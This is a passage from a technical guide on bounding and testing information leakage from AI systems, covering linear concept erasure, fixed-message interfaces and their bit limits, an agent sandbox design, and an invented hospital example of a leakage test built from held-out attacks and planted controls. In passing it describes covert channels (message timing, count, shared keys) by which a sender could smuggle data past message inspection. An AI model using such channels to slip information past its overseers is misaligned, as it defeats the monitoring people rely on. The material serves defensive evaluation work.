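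A linear guarantee is enough when the developer controls what reads the representation, for example when only one linear classifier ever receives it. A developer who publishes the representations can claim only that they carry no linear signal in the data used to fit the method. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide the information from every nonlinear model without destroying the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

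### Messages from a fixed list

A narrow interface limits all observers, linear or not, by giving them little to observe. If a system can send only one of m fixed messages, the message C satisfies:

I(S;C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ m

With m possible messages, the chance of guessing the secret can rise to at most m times its earlier value. If there are 16 possible messages, the leak is at most 4 bits, and the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 16 in 10,000.

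These limits cover only the choice of message. A system that can also choose among eight delays can convey another 3 bits with each message. The designer therefore has to fix the timing and length of the messages. The designer also has to fix their number, because 32 messages of 4 bits each can carry a whole 128-bit key.

Restricting the messages is also more reliable than inspecting them. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that a log with a normal distribution of messages can be compatible with very different amounts of leakage.

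One test of a restricted interface used a language model that reads incident reports and chooses one of 16 routes for each. A fixed program finds the route in the model's message and passes on only a standard code for it, or a rejection if it finds no valid route. The program has 17 possible outputs, so each can carry at most 4.1 bits.

Most of those bits describe the route, which the receiver needs to know. Other private details in the report can affect the code only when the model fails to choose the right route. Pandey and colleagues prove that if a private yes-or-no fact is true for half the reports on every route, the number of bits the code reveals about that fact, beyond what the route reveals, is at most twice the error rate. The model misrouted or failed to route 1.4% of reports, so the limit was 0.028 bits per message.

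This limit holds for any sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver. A sender can exceed it only by making more routing errors. The gate then depends on the number of those errors, which the developer can count directly without having to anticipate any attack.

The limit of 0.028 bits applies to a single message. If the same fact affects many messages, the limits add up, and the proof for later messages can't rely on both values of the fact still being equally likely to the receiver. Without that assumption, the limit in this experiment was 0.163 bits per message, so after seven messages the combined limit no longer rules out that the receiver knows the fact for certain. The result also doesn't help when the receiver needs free text.

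The strictest interface allows no message at all. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents in which no process that can read private data may also send it. The paper lists the assumptions behind each proof and what the proof does not cover, which is good practice for any gate. For example, one proof shows that a tool cannot name a file outside its permitted folders. It covers only the text of the file path, so the system has to check separately for links that lead outside those folders.

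### A gate built from attacks

Many systems meet none of these conditions. In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to rewrite patients' letters so that readers cannot tell whether a patient has a certain diagnosis. The letters are free text, and the readers are people, not linear classifiers. Half the patients in the development data have the diagnosis. The developers tuned the system until their probe's accuracy fell from 80% to 51%.

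Before testing, the hospital decides that the gate must rule out an outsider who has 10,000 labelled letters and can guess the diagnosis correctly at least 55% of the time.

A separate team then uses letters from the finished system to train three new attacks. One counts words, one compares letters by meaning, and one is a fine-tuned language model. The developers have seen neither the attacks nor the test letters. Tramèr and colleagues took a similar precaution. They trained 26,000 models to choose their image and 2,000 to choose the threshold, then discarded them all and trained new ones for the final test. To do this, the hospital needs a second team and a supply of labelled letters that the developers cannot use.

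The testers also need positive controls with leaks of the size the gate has to catch. To make one, they copy the letters and insert a cue that reveals the diagnosis into a tenth of them. An ideal attack is right about all of those and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. The testers make one control with the cue in a single word, one with it in the meaning of a sentence, and one with it in the order of the paragraphs. They have to retrain the attacks for each control, which at least triples the computation required.

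Suppose the attacks find the cues in words and meaning but miss the one in paragraph order. A low score on the real letters would then not show whether their paragraph order leaks information. The hospital can look for a better attack, or it can put the paragraphs of every letter in the same order so that the order can't leak anything.

### Setting the pass mark

Each attack guesses whether the patient has the diagnosis for 2,500 new letters, half of which are about patients who do. If nothing leaks, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The hospital passes the system only if all three attacks score between 47% and 53%. The table shows how often a system would pass the test with one attack, for different values of that attack's long-run accuracy.

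| Attack's long-run accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 52% | 84% |
| 53% | 50% |
| 54% | 16% |
| 55% | 2% |

The gate reliably catches a five-point leak but usually misses a two-point leak. The hospital would need about four times as many letters to halve the smallest leak the gate can reliably catch.

He and colleagues set their margin by shuffling the labels, which shows how well an attack can score by luck. Because only 34 X-rays in each test set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, they counted a result as a leak only if its AUC was above 0.578. A margin this wide could let a moderate leak through, so a tester should report the margin along with the result.

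The lower limit of 47% guards against guesses that an attacker could reverse, as with the stories about secret words, and it requires no extra data. A new attack should learn which way to guess, so a score of 40% may also indicate a coding error or a difference between the training and test letters. The system should not pass in any of these cases.

If 2% of the letters reveal the diagnosis outright, the attack's average accuracy is only 51%, and the system passes 98% of the time. The testers therefore also use the guesses they already have to check the 50 letters on which each attack is most confident. An attack that guesses at random should get about 25 of these right, and the hospital rejects the system if the number is below 15 or above 35. If the attack recognises the 50 revealing letters, it will get all of them right, and the hospital will reject the system.

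### Retries and a direct check

The hospital allows two attempts, each with new letters. A system that an attack can exploit with 55% accuracy has about a 2% chance of passing a single attempt, and just over a 4% chance of passing at least one of two. With 20 attempts, the chance would be 36%. Adding attacks does not raise the chance of passing, because a system has to pass all of them.

These figures assume that after a failure the developers learn only that they failed. If the testers explain how an attack succeeded, the developers will fix that particular fault, and the attack becomes another development tool. The testers then have to replace it before the next attempt. Limited retries therefore take time and require twice as many sealed letters, and the hospital has to be willing to cancel the release after a second failure.

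Finally, the hospital measures the outcome it cares about by having clinicians read 400 letters and guess the diagnosis. They may notice clues that the attacks miss, such as a drug that doctors prescribe for little else. At five minutes per letter, this takes about 33 hours. The hospital rejects the system if the clinicians are right less than 45% or more than 55% of the time. If their true accuracy were 60%, the hospital would reject the system about 98% of the time. The sample is too small to detect a true accuracy of 55% reliably, so the hospital still needs the automated attacks. When the data is filtered text for training a model, the equivalent check is to train a student model on the text and test it for the trait.

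On the first attempt, the language-model attack is right 57% of the time, because letters about patients with the diagnosis mention follow-up appointments more often. The testers tell the developers, who remove the pattern. The testers then build a different language-model attack and repeat the controls. On the second attempt, the three attacks score 50.4%, 51.6% and 49.1%. Each gets 22 to 29 of its 50 most confident guesses right, and the clinicians are right 51% of the time.

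The hospital can now report that three attacks, each trained on 10,000 labelled letters, failed to predict the diagnosis from this version's letters. The same attacks detected five-point leaks planted in words and in meaning, and a system they could exploit with 55% accuracy would have had less than a 5% chance of passing in two attempts. These results don't show that the letters hide the diagnosis from everyone. A more capable attacker might still predict it, as might one who also sees when the hospital sent each letter. An updated model needs a new test.
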